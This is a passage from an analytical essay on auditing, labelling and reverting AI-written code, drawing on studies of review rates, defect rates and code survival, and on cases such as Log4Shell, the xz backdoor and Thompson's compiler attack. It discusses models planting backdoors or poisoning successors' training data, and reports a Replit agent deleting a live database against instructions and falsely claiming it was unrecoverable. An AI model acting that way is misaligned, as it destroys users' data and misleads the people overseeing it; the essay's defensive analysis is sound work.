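Some open-source projects refuse AI-written code altogether. Tom's Hardware reports bans at Gentoo, a version of Linux, and at NetBSD, a separate operating system. The Russian report *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026) dates NetBSD's ban to 2024 and says System76 has banned AI content from COSMIC, its desktop software. According to Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026), the graphics project Mesa allows generated code but requires contributors to understand what they submit.

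Babka's objection also applies to bans. A maintainer can reject a patch that looks AI-written, but can't prove that a plausible one is human-written, so a ban depends mainly on contributors' honesty. A ban probably reduces the amount of AI-written code, but it also gives anyone who breaks it a strong reason to remove every trace of AI use, which makes the remaining AI-written code harder to find.

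### Whether labelling from now on would help

Labels that record only that AI was involved are less useful than they might seem. After five years at the original rates, the payments system has 16.1 million lines, of which 8.4 million are new or rewritten. Without labels, the operator could use commit dates to find those 8.4 million lines and treat them all as suspect. Perfect labels would narrow the search to the 6.3 million that AI wrote, which saves only a quarter of the work. The saving shrinks as AI's share of new code rises.

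Labels that name the model are far more useful. If three models had each written a third of the AI-written code and only one model was faulty, these labels would cut the search from 8.4 million lines to 2.1 million.

An operator can collect such labels more easily than the kernel project, which depended on contributors to add them by hand. It can choose its staff's coding tools, set those tools to record the model version automatically, and block any merge that lacks a record. Konstantin Ryabitsev, a kernel developer, found it "pretty easy" to teach an agent to note whether it had helped with the design, the code or the tests. The operator would also have to keep the records for as long as the code runs, including when it squashes commits or moves to a new repository. For outside packages, it could only ask suppliers to do the same.

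With these precautions, labelling code from now on would make it practical for the operator to search its own codebase later for one model's code, if the search was prompted by an ordinary fault. The labels would help much less if the operator suspected that a model or a person had left some off on purpose. Any unlabelled function could then be the one it was looking for, so it would have to examine all 8.4 million lines.

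## Auditing AI-written code, and what to do if its author proves untrustworthy

Once an operator has a list of suspect code, auditors have to work out what the code does and whether it can stay. If an AI wrote it, they may have no author to ask, as they often would with human-written code.

### Code that no person has ever understood

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that programmers' main product is their own understanding of how a program handles some part of the world. He called this understanding a theory and treated the program's text as secondary. A programmer who has the theory can explain what each part of the program is for, justify the way it works, and see how to fit in a change without spoiling the design.

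One of his examples was a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. When a second group of programmers set out to extend it, the original group gave them the annotated code, written design discussions and personal advice. In several major cases the second group still proposed additions that ignored what the design already offered and would have ruined its simplicity. The original group saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original group's help, and after about ten years their patches had made the original structure useless.

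Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running. He thought it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documentation alone, and advised a new team to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh. His evidence was thin, consisting of two cases and a philosophical argument that such knowledge can't be written down as rules. Many organisations maintain programs whose original programmers left long ago, which is consistent with Naur's view. He expected such maintenance to be possible but expensive, and thought new programmers would nearly always know at least some of the original team's theory.

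AI-written code could make his extreme case common. If an engineer asks an agent for a feature and merges the result after a glance, no person has ever known why the code works as it does. The engineer still knows what the feature is for, which is part of the theory, and one who argued with the agent over the design may know much more. Code written with AI help also isn't necessarily harder to take over. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled experiment in which developers who later extended such code had no more trouble with it than with code written without AI.

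The operator could also ask a model to explain the code. The model normally has no memory of writing it, so unless someone kept the session logs, it has to work from the text, as Naur's second group did. That is often enough to explain what the code does. Suppose a routine in the payments system rejects transfers after 4:30 p.m. A model can point this out, and an engineer can confirm it with a test. But the code may not show whether the limit comes from a central bank rule or from a guess by the model that wrote the code when nobody specified a time. If asked for the reason, a model may give a convincing answer even if it is wrong.

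In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents describe their own mistakes. When they asked an agent to review code in which it had introduced a security flaw, it identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average, so an auditor who relied on these agents alone would have missed three in ten of the flaws. When they asked it to explain its choices, it attributed the flawed one to similar code elsewhere in the project 76.5% of the time. This explanation is believable overall, because the agents' work changed when the researchers varied the security of that other code, but an auditor can't tell whether it is the real reason in any single case.

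### More code than people can review

Operators can avoid much of this work later if people understand the code before they merge it. Whether they can depends on how fast code arrives and how fast reviewers read:

unread lines per year = lines submitted − (hours of review × lines read per hour)

*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) found that 200 lines an hour or less is an effective review rate. The hypothetical payments system gains 1.5 million new and rewritten lines in its first year, which would take 7,500 hours to review at 200 lines an hour. If the reviewers have only 5,000 hours, half a million lines go unreviewed. The operator can delay those changes, merge them unread, or have the reviewers read 300 lines an hour and miss more defects.

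He and colleagues studied a company that faced this choice, a seller of customer-support software with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers obtained records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after the developer began using AI. To account for company-wide trends, they also tracked developers whose AI use did not change in the same months.

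The company reached its target in the tenth month. AI caused only part of the increase, and the researchers' main estimate is that using it raised a developer's output by a factor of 1.46. By the end, AI had written about 90% of pull requests, according to the company's own labels.

| | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
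| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company's number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines.

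People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, if 21% of 3.1 times as many received a written comment. But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11% of the old total to 32% of a total 3.1 times as large. An operator auditing this code later would have no reviewer to consult about those changes.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It doesn't show that the unreviewed code is sound, because engineers only revert faults they have noticed. He and colleagues also warn that counting reverts doesn't capture defects, incidents and maintenance problems. A hidden security flaw could stay in the code for years without affecting any of these figures.

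The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so a bank or power company may see a smaller surge. AI adoption raised output by 44% in newer code repositories but by only about 12% in those created before 2022, and the researchers could not distinguish the smaller effect from chance. Critical systems tend to be old, so their reviewers may have more time to adapt.

Open-source projects have a similar shortage of review. *On Autopilot? (2026)* found that most pull requests co-written by a person and an AI were closed without any explicit review. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with code review experience, who said that the effort of reviewing depends on whether the contributor explains the change, tests it and takes responsibility for it afterwards. If the contributor doesn't do this work, the reviewer has to. Rahman and colleagues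 also cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, but AI-written pull requests at their company took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

### Reading 6.3 million lines

After five years, the payments system contains 6.3 million AI-written lines, about as many as the entire codebase at He and colleagues' company, which had reached 6.5 million. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 31,500 hours to read them all, or 18 person-years at 1,750 working hours a year. Without labels to separate AI-written lines from other recent ones, auditors would have to read 8.4 million lines, which would take 24 person-years.

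Either figure is affordable for a system that carries a country's payments. A team of 18 could finish the smaller job in a year if each auditor read code for eight hours a day, but few people can concentrate on unfamiliar code for that long. At two hours a day, the job would take 72 people a year, and they would all need to know both the programming language and the payments business.

They would also miss many defects. Reviewers who kept to the recommended rate in Kemerer and Paulk's data found a little more than half of the defects in the code. Those reviewers were checking short programs they had written themselves for a training course, so strangers reading a large system would probably do worse. If the AI-written code contained 1,000 serious defects, reviewers who read all of it once might miss nearly 500.

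Models can read code much faster than people, so an ordinary audit would use them to decide which files people should read first. This is less attractive if doubts about a model's trustworthiness prompted the audit.

### How many flaws auditors should expect

Some published defect rates for AI-written code are high. *Securing AI-Generated Code (2026)* cites one study in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests, and another in which 12.1% of AI-attributed Python files on GitHub contained a detectable weakness. *Beyond Passing Tests (2026)* describes BaxBench, a benchmark in which researchers broke into about half of the AI-written web applications that worked correctly. The rates differ so much partly because some researchers choose tasks in which security mistakes are easy to make.

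Most of them also lack a human comparison, as *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran automated checkers on the code before and after each of 302,600 AI-written commits and found 484,366 new issues. About 89% of these were code smells, patterns that make code harder to maintain but may not make it fail. The count can help an auditor estimate the workload, but it can't show whether AI increased that workload because there is no matching figure for human-written code.

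*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) provides a better comparison. It covers 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents and 4,027 from people, the latter drawn from projects that agents also contributed to. All were opened between December 2024 and July 2025. An automated search found signs of a security weakness, such as a password written into the code, in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones.

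Kraishan then looked for reverts within 90 days of merging. The rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for an agent called Devin. The rates for the other three agents were too close to the human rate to distinguish from it. He searched for revert-like messages on commits to the most-changed file in each pull request, so he may have counted some reverts of other changes to the same file.

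The large gap between Codex and Devin suggests that an operator should find out which tool wrote the code before estimating how bad it is. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because developers may give different agents different jobs. Claude Code had the highest rate of security warnings, at 9.5%, but its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, and longer changes have more room for weaknesses.

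The results are also more than a year old. Sun and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and found that the security of an agent's code still depends heavily on the code around it. In one experiment with 20 tasks, they removed a section from a real C or C++ project and had the agent write a replacement. The agent did each task twice, once when similar code elsewhere in the project was secure and once when it was insecure. The share of secure replacements was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when the similar code was insecure. Telling the agents to be careful helped but did not solve the problem.

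In a second experiment, agents wrote web applications alongside unrelated applications in the same project. The effect was much smaller, at 3.4% compared with a project that had no neighbouring applications. People copy flawed code too, and the study did not compare the agents with human programmers. But the result gives auditors a practical rule, which is to search the rest of the project for similar code whenever they find a flaw.

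Duplication makes that search longer. *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (Anderson, Parker and Tan, 2025) cites an analysis by the company GitClear that found an eightfold increase in duplicated blocks of code between 2020 and 2024. The timing fits the spread of AI tools, but GitClear's figure doesn't separate AI-written code from the rest. Copies of a flaw may also have changed slightly, so a search for identical text can miss them.

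### When one model's flaws appear everywhere

So far the auditors have been looking for ordinary mistakes. The hardest case is when the operator learns, after years of use, that the model itself can't be trusted. It may have a systematic flaw, such as a habit of skipping a certain security check. Someone may have tampered with its training so that it writes weak code in particular circumstances. Or the model may be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

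In each of these cases, the defects are correlated. Suppose 100 banks each run a system with a 1% chance of containing a critical flaw. If the flaws arise independently, the expected number of affected banks is one, and the chance that ten or more are affected is less than one in ten million. Now suppose one model wrote the relevant code for all of them, with a 1% chance that it put the same critical flaw in every system. The expected number is still one, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 banks are vulnerable at once. Each bank's own risk is the same in both cases, but a regulator responsible for the whole banking system faces a much greater risk of widespread failure in the second.

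Switching some banks to another supplier's model would help, but perhaps less than expected. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini identical requests for automation scripts. Of the 17 types of vulnerability they identified, nine appeared in code from all three and 14 in code from at least two. This overlap may overstate the danger, because an attacker can't always break into two scripts in the same way just because they share a type of vulnerability. Kahn and Hastings used another model, Claude Code, to find the vulnerabilities, so any that it tends to overlook would be missing from the count.

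Human programmers make correlated mistakes as well. Knight and Leveson (1986) compared 27 versions of a program that different people had written independently from the same specification. In a million tests, several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would by chance. AI increases the scale of the problem, because one model can write code for thousands of organisations, including competitors that have never shared a programmer.

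Correlation also makes an accidental flaw easier to deal with once someone has found it. If a model always skips the same check, engineers can automate a search for the pattern and run it on every affected system. This doesn't work for a deliberate flaw whose author has given it a different form in each place.

### Asking the same model to check its work

A company that reviews AI-written code with AI may be relying on the same model to write the code and to check it. If two reviewers each catch 70% of flaws and their misses are independent, 9% of the flaws get past both. If they miss exactly the same flaws, the second review catches nothing new and 30% get past both.

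Reviews by the same model probably fall somewhere in between. Sun and colleagues' agents often recognised a flaw they had just introduced, so a separate review is useful even when the same model does it. Claude's reviews of the Bun translation also caught errors Claude had made. But both results concern accidental mistakes. If someone has trained a model to insert a certain weakness, they may also have trained it to approve that weakness in review, which would make a clean result from that model worthless.

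A different supplier's model is a better choice of reviewer, and people are better still for the most sensitive code. The operator still has to check that the two reviewers don't use the same underlying model, and even separate models may have learned from much of the same public code.

### What compilers teach about trusting tools

Programmers faced a version of this problem long before AI wrote code. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how a compiler could hide a backdoor that does not appear in any source code.

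Thompson first considered a compiler that adds a second password, known only to the attacker, whenever it translates the program that checks passwords. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would see the rule that does this. But compilers are programs too, and an existing compiler usually translates the next version. Thompson therefore added another rule, which makes the compiler insert both rules whenever it translates a compiler. The attacker compiles this version once and then deletes both rules from the source. The source code of the compiler and the password program is then clean, but every new copy of the compiler still contains the backdoor. Thompson concluded that reading source code can't protect anyone from an untrustworthy tool.

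David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, developed a countermeasure called diverse double-compiling, which he described in full in a 2009 dissertation. It needs the suspect compiler, its source code and a second compiler from elsewhere. The second compiler translates the suspect compiler's source code into a new program. This program and the suspect compiler will contain different instructions, because different compilers made them, but they should do the same job. The tester then uses the new program to translate the same source code again. If the process is exactly repeatable, the result should match the suspect compiler bit for bit unless the suspect compiler contains a hidden backdoor.

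The second compiler can have flaws and need not be fully trustworthy, as long as it is free of the same backdoor, so an attacker would need to corrupt both compilers in a compatible way. The method shows only that a compiler matches its source code. Someone still has to read the source code to learn whether it is harmless.

An operator can't apply this directly to a coding model. A compiler's task is exactly specified, so two trustworthy compilers can lead to identical results, but two trustworthy models given the same request will write different programs. Engineers can instead have a second model write the same component and compare the two versions' behavior on many inputs. This catches ordinary mistakes unless both models make the same ones. It would probably miss a backdoor that is triggered only by one secret value, because the tests are unlikely to include that value.

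In one respect, AI-written code is easier to check than Thompson's compiler. The model produces source code that people can read, so any flaw must be in the text, however well disguised. That advantage disappears if a model also wrote the tools that turn the text into a running program. Liu and colleagues mention a compiler to which Claude is the leading contributor, with nearly 500,000 lines added within a few weeks. Wheeler's method would work on such a compiler, as long as the second compiler came from a different source.

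### Two searches for a buried flaw

Log4Shell shows how hard it is to remove even a known mistake. It was a flaw in Log4j, a free Java component that programs use to record events. Because of a feature added in 2013, an attacker who got a certain line of text into the record could make Log4j fetch and run code from the attacker's computer. The feature was in public source code for eight years before the danger became widely known in December 2021.

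By then everyone knew the component's name and the affected versions, but operators still had to find out where it was. Google engineers found that more than 80% of the affected Java packages depended on Log4j only indirectly, through at least one other package. An inventory that covers only top-level components, as the Cyber Resilience Act allows, would have missed Log4j in those packages. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board reported in 2022 that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response, slightly more than it would take to read all 6.3 million AI-written lines in the payments system.

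A flaw that a coding model repeats in the code it writes could be harder to trace than Log4Shell, because no inventory would list it. Engineers would have to search for the flawed pattern in their own code and in every package they use.

The backdoor in xz, a compression program found on most Linux systems, was deliberate. One unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin, had run the project for years. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing in 2021, did useful work for about two years and gained the right to publish new versions. In early 2024 this person released two versions with a backdoor that could give an attacker control of some Linux servers. The harmful code was inside files that looked like test data, and the script that activated it was in the release package but not in version control, so someone who read only the code in version control would not have seen it.

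Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the xz backdoor about five weeks after its first release because logging in to a machine took half a second longer than he expected. Most of the affected Linux versions were still in testing, so operators could go back to an earlier version of xz. No routine audit was close to finding the backdoor, and a slightly better-made one might have reached servers worldwide.

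Collin then had to decide what to do about Jia Tan's other contributions. An untrustworthy model would pose the same problem on a much larger scale. He reviewed the earlier commits and published a cleaned version two months later. In one commit he found a misplaced full stop that had disabled a security feature without anyone noticing. He could do this review because xz is small and he understood it thoroughly. The operator of the payments system would have to check 6.3 million lines, many of which nobody has ever understood.

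### What Anthropic reports about its own code

AI developers face this risk too. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of Anthropic's merged production code, citing the company's August 2026 risk report. If Claude proved untrustworthy, Anthropic would have to audit the systems it uses to train and monitor Claude.

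In February, Anthropic assessed several ways Claude Opus 4.6 could cause serious harm from inside an organisation, including putting backdoors in code to help future misaligned models and corrupting those models' training data. The second resembles Thompson's compiler, since a tool would pass a hidden defect to its successor. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the overall rating as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic also expected narrow backdoors planted through deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch".

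By August Anthropic was less confident. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" for a category that includes models tampering with an organisation's systems, citing recent security incidents involving its models. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have a severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and has gone unnoticed. If they did, it thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Pull request review is one of those safeguards, and a shortage of reviewers like the one He and colleagues found would weaken it.

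These are a company's judgments about its own product, and outsiders have had limited means of checking them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the review was based solely on the report and that Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing. METR could therefore test the company's reasoning but not inspect the code. The ratings are also little use to a bank that runs Claude's code, because Anthropic's internal reviews don't cover what Claude writes for customers.

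### Auditing after trust is lost

If the operator knows what the flaw looks like, its engineers can search for it, repair each instance, and keep the rest of the AI-written code.

An operator that knows only that the model is untrustworthy has to start with the code that could do the most damage. Suppose 5% of the 6.3 million AI-written lines move money, control access or handle secret keys. One reading of these 315,000 lines would take 1,575 hours. Four readings by different people would take 6,300 hours, or 3.6 person-years. If each reading found half of the remaining flaws, about 6% of the original flaws would be left. The real share would be higher, because careful readers tend to miss the same flaws.

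For accidental flaws, that may be good enough. But an attacker needs only one backdoor, and would have designed it to survive this kind of reading. While the audit continues, the operator can limit what the suspect code can reach, for example by having separate, trusted software check every large transfer. If the operator believes someone planted a flaw but can't find it, replacing those 315,000 lines is safer than reading them a fifth time. They amount to less than 60% of the size of Bun before its translation. The people who write the new code would also gain the understanding that Naur thought a program needs.

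## Undoing AI-written changes after they are merged

An engineer can often revert yesterday's change within minutes, but a change from last year usually takes much longer to undo because people and agents have since built on it and it has been running on live data.

### How a revert works

When an engineer reverts a commit, Git compares three versions of each file the commit changed: the one just before the commit, the one just after it, and the current one. If nobody has since edited the lines that the commit changed, Git restores the earlier text. It leaves the rest of the file alone, so later work there survives.

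Suppose the payments system charges €2 for each transfer, and an agent's commit changes the fee to 0.1% of the amount. A month later, an engineer edits the same line to cap the fee at €50. If the operator then reverts the agent's commit, the current line matches neither of the older versions. Git cannot determine whether the cap should stay, so it stops and reports a conflict. The engineer can resolve this one easily, because a flat fee of €2 needs no cap. Resolving dozens of such conflicts in code that nobody understands could take weeks.

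A revert can also go wrong without any conflict. Suppose the agent put the fee calculation into a new function, and a colleague later used that function in the program that prints monthly statements. The two pieces of code are in different files, so Git removes the function and reports success, but the statement program no longer works. A Java compiler would catch the mistake, but a Python program might start normally and fail only at the end of the month, when it first calls the missing function. Engineers therefore have to rerun the tests even when Git reports no conflicts.

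Developers can avoid many conflicts by first reverting the later commits that depend on the unwanted one, starting with the newest. But this also throws away good work, including bug fixes.

### How quickly the chance of a clean revert falls

A simple model shows how much the age of a change matters. Assume that someone touches the changed code every 90 days on average, at random times, and that any touch spoils a clean revert. The chance of a clean revert t days after merging is then

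chance of a clean revert = e^(−t/90)

where e is about 2.718. The chance is 72% after 30 days, 14% after 180 days and 2% after a year.

An operator that stops trusting a model after five years of use might have to undo five years of commits. If those commits were spread evenly over that time, only about 5% would still revert cleanly, and nearly all of those would be from the last few months.

The 90-day figure is an assumption, but there is some data to compare it with. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed code that people and agents had added to 215 open-source projects, tracking each change for at least five months. In that time, later commits altered about 45% of the human-written blocks of adjacent lines. The model predicts at least 81%, so it is too pessimistic about a single block.

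Whole pull requests are less likely to stay unchanged. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) is a November 2026 re-analysis of this code by the same researchers. Within 30 days of merging, later commits had changed at least one line in 46% of the human pull requests and 52% of those from Devin, an agent that developers give whole tasks to. The model predicts only 28%. For it to match the human figure, someone would have to change each pull request every 49 days on average.

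The two results are consistent because a pull request usually contains several blocks, and a change to any of them can prevent a clean revert of the whole. If a pull request has ten blocks and someone changes each one every 900 days on average, independently of the others, then someone changes part of the pull request every 90 days on average. Smaller commits therefore keep more of the work reversible. The model leaves out code elsewhere that, like the statement program, has come to depend on the change.

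### Ways to undo a change without reverting it

Careful operators try to catch faults while a change is still easy to undo. In a staged release, they send perhaps 1% of the traffic to the new version while the old version handles the rest. They then raise the share in steps, and if something goes wrong, they send all traffic back to the old version, which is still running.

Suppose the payments system handles a million transfers an hour, a new fault damages one in every hundred, and engineers take two hours to notice. A full release would damage 20,000 transfers, but a staged release that starts with 1% of the traffic would damage only 200. The engineers might take longer to notice so few errors, though. A staged release also catches only faults that appear during the rollout, so it would miss a backdoor that waits for a secret value.

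A feature switch is a setting that determines whether the program runs the new code or the old. The operator can turn the new code off within seconds, without installing anything. But the old code must stay in the system, and it can stop working as the code around it changes unless someone keeps testing it. Ten switches allow 1,024 combinations, and few teams can test them all. Teams therefore tend to delete the old code once they trust the new, after which undoing the change requires a revert.

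Reverting code can make a failure worse if a switch then activates older code. This happened at the American trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, long before AI wrote trading software. Its programmers had reused a switch that once controlled an old trading function, and its staff failed to install the new code on one of eight servers. When trading opened, the switch started the old function on that server, which sent out many unintended orders. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, staff then removed the new code from the other seven servers, so those began running the old function too. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

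Databases need extra care because the old code expects data in the old form. Suppose a new version splits a column of full names into first names and surnames and deletes the original column. If the operator reverts the code, the old version looks for a column that no longer exists.

To avoid this, engineers add the new columns beside the old one, copy the data across and have the program write to both. They later switch the program to reading from the new columns, and delete the old column only when they are confident they won't need it. Until then, they can revert the code without losing data. This takes longer than a direct change, and someone has to remember to delete the old column.

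### What a revert can't restore

Reverting a change doesn't undo what the program has already done. If the program deleted data, the operator needs a backup, and restoring last night's backup loses today's transactions unless a separate log recorded them. A bank can't take back an email, and if it sent money to the wrong account at another bank, it can only ask for the money back. At Keeper, removing the disputed matchmaking rules would affect only future matches, so users wouldn't get back the matches they have already missed.

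Altered records may be the hardest to correct. Suppose a fault in a bank's software miscalculates interest slightly for eight months. By then the wrong balances have been used in tax statements and loan decisions. Engineers can revert the faulty code in an afternoon, but they then have to recalculate every account from the original transactions, and the bank has to work out whom it owes money.

Agents can also cause damage without changing any code. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Reverting the code would not have restored the records, because the agent had run a command on the data itself. The agent claimed that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin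 got it back.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and called this "unacceptable". He said the company had backups and had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically. For a critical system, the separation matters more than the backups because it prevents the agent from deleting live data in the first place.

Amazon disputes the cause of a similar case. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a live system, and that it chose to delete and recreate the environment, causing a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. Amazon confirmed that a tool for tracking cloud costs had failed in one region, but blamed misconfigured access permissions and said the same could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Even if Amazon is right, a person would probably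 have hesitated longer before deleting a live environment.

### How long agents' code stays unchanged

How often an operator can still revert cleanly depends on how soon others change the code. Several research teams have measured this for agents' code, and most use survival curves, which show the share of lines still unchanged after each number of days. The formula for clean reverts is also a survival curve, for code that faces the same risk of being changed every day.

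Researchers compare two groups by calculating a hazard ratio. Suppose that on a given day developers change 10 of every 1,000 human-written lines that are still unchanged. A hazard ratio of 0.83 for agents' code means that developers change 8.3 of every 1,000 still-unchanged agent-written lines that day. A ratio above 1 would mean that agents' lines change sooner. Each ratio has a range of uncertainty, and if that range includes 1, there may be no difference between the groups.

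GitClear gave the earliest warning, after analysing about 153 million changed lines of code from 2020 to 2023. It measured churn, the share of lines that developers revert or update within two weeks of writing them. Churn rose as AI assistants spread, and GitClear projected that it would double between 2021 and 2024. But *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that GitClear compared the periods before and after the launch of GitHub's Copilot, not AI-written code with human-written code. GitClear's count of duplicated code has the same weakness.

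*Will It Survive?* directly compares how long agent-written and human-written code lasts in the same projects. In the first two weeks, later commits changed 9.6% of human lines, 12.0% of Devin's, and 8.3% of those from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code combined, which developers supervise more closely. Over the whole period, agents' code had a hazard ratio of 0.83 (range 0.75 to 0.93), meaning it lasted somewhat longer than human code. The difference came mainly from Copilot and Codex.

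That result gives each pull request the same weight, regardless of length. When the researchers weighted each line equally instead, a few very large pull requests dominated, and the ratio moved to 0.91, with a range that included 1. Agents' code did not change significantly sooner than human code under either method.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. The hazard ratio for changes to agents' lines, relative to human lines, was 1.11 (range 0.85 to 1.45), which is compatible with no difference. For corrective changes alone, which are mostly bug fixes, the ratio was 1.49. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. That gap is small for any one file, but across the 6.3 million AI-written lines of the payments system, it would mean bug fixes changing about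 82,000 more lines.

Code from agents also needed relatively more maintenance in projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review. The ratio was about 6% higher for every additional 10 percentage points in that share. This is consistent with reviewers catching some of the problems, but the evidence is weak because the six project characteristics that Xia and Miller examined together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

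Reverts are too rare to support firm conclusions. Xia and Miller found a ratio of 1.42 for lines that a revert removed, but the range was 0.57 to 3.54. Kraishan found that the revert rate was lower than the human rate for Codex and higher for Devin, which suggests that an average over all agents may not be informative.

In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (2026), Popescu and colleagues checked commits after three days, one week and three weeks, and reached a less favourable result for agents. Rahman and colleagues reported that human commits kept all their added lines more often than commits from any of the five agents they studied, although the differences were small.

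These disagreements matter less to an operator because the age of a change affects the chance of a clean revert far more than whether a person or an agent wrote it. That chance falls from 72% after 30 days to 14% after 180 days. If the ratios for lines also apply to whole changes, a ratio of 0.83 would raise the 180-day chance to 19%, and a ratio of 1.11 would lower it to 11%.

### Why the studies disagree

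Researchers must make many choices to calculate a hazard ratio, such as whether moving a line to another file counts as changing it and whether to include third-party code that a project has copied. To find out how much these choices matter, Rahman and colleagues ran 88 versions of their analysis on the same data, half for Devin and half for the four supervised agents.

Code from the supervised agents lasted longer than human code in 24 of the 44 versions and changed sooner in only one. The other 19 showed no clear difference. Copilot accounts for most of this result, so it may not hold for Claude Code or Cursor, which contributed few pull requests.

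For Devin, the researchers could get almost any answer:

| How the researchers counted | Devin's hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Each line equally | 0.90 |
| Each pull request equally | 1.19 |
| Each block of adjacent lines equally | 1.56 |
| Each line equally, without Devin's largest pull request | 1.42 |
| Each line equally, only pull requests with at least eight months of follow-up | 1.70 |

A single pull request contained 42% of Devin's lines, and later commits changed less than 5% of those lines. This pull request makes Devin's code look durable when each line counts equally, but the eight-month rule happens to exclude it, which explains much of the jump to 1.70. These ratios compare Devin's code with human code from all the projects together. When the researchers compared code only within the same project, none of the 22 versions showed a clear difference. But only 31 projects contained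 both kinds of code, so the comparison could have missed even a twofold difference.

How researchers calculate uncertainty matters just as much. A commit that reformats a file may change a thousand lines, but it is one decision by one person. Treating those lines as a thousand independent events makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. When Rahman and colleagues treated lines as independent, they found that Devin's code changed sooner than human code in 15 of the 22 versions of the analysis that compared code across projects. When they allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together, the number fell to three, no more than chance would produce.

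The finding that agents' code needs more bug fixes also depends on how commits are classified as bug fixes. One commit in the data has a message that begins with "fix" but only restyles 128 of Devin's lines. Keyword rules count it as a bug fix, while two of the three language models the researchers tried do not. When the researchers repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data, they got a ratio of 0.68 using mainly keywords and 1.37 using language models, and neither was clearly different from 1.

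This doesn't refute the original ratio of 1.49. Xia and Miller labelled commits using keywords and a language model, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with a person's on a sample of 100 commits. They also studied different projects over a different period. The finding of extra bug fixes is plausible, but it needs to be confirmed on a second set of projects.

All these results describe older agents. The code in the re-analysis was added to its projects before August 2025, and Xia and Miller's data end in May 2026. Newer models may write code that lasts longer, or developers may trust them with harder work that needs more changes.

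### Who changes agents' code later

In the re-analysis, people made 87.7% of the commits that changed agents' code, close to the 83% that Sawada and colleagues found for files. The human share falls to 83.7% if commits naming an agent as co-author also count as agent commits, and any unlabelled AI use would lower it further.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri et al., 2026) seems to contradict this. According to Rahman and colleagues, it found that the same agent made about 70% of the follow-up fixes to its pull requests. But it counted only confirmed fixes within 30 days, a small part of all later work. Devin's changes to its own code came a median of 2.8 days after merging, and many continued the original task. A study that covers only the first weeks will therefore attribute a larger share of the later work to agents than one that covers half a year.

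Xia and Miller found a larger role for agents, which made nearly half of all changes to lines written by agents, though people still made more than half of the bug fixes. They selected projects where agents had been active for at least three months, and their data extend to a later date, so agents may be taking over more of the maintenance as teams get used to them.

An agent's code is harder to revert after people have corrected it, because each correction can conflict with the revert and the operator may want to keep the correction. However, whoever made the correction had to understand at least part of the code and may be able to help replace it.

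### Whether code lasts because it is good

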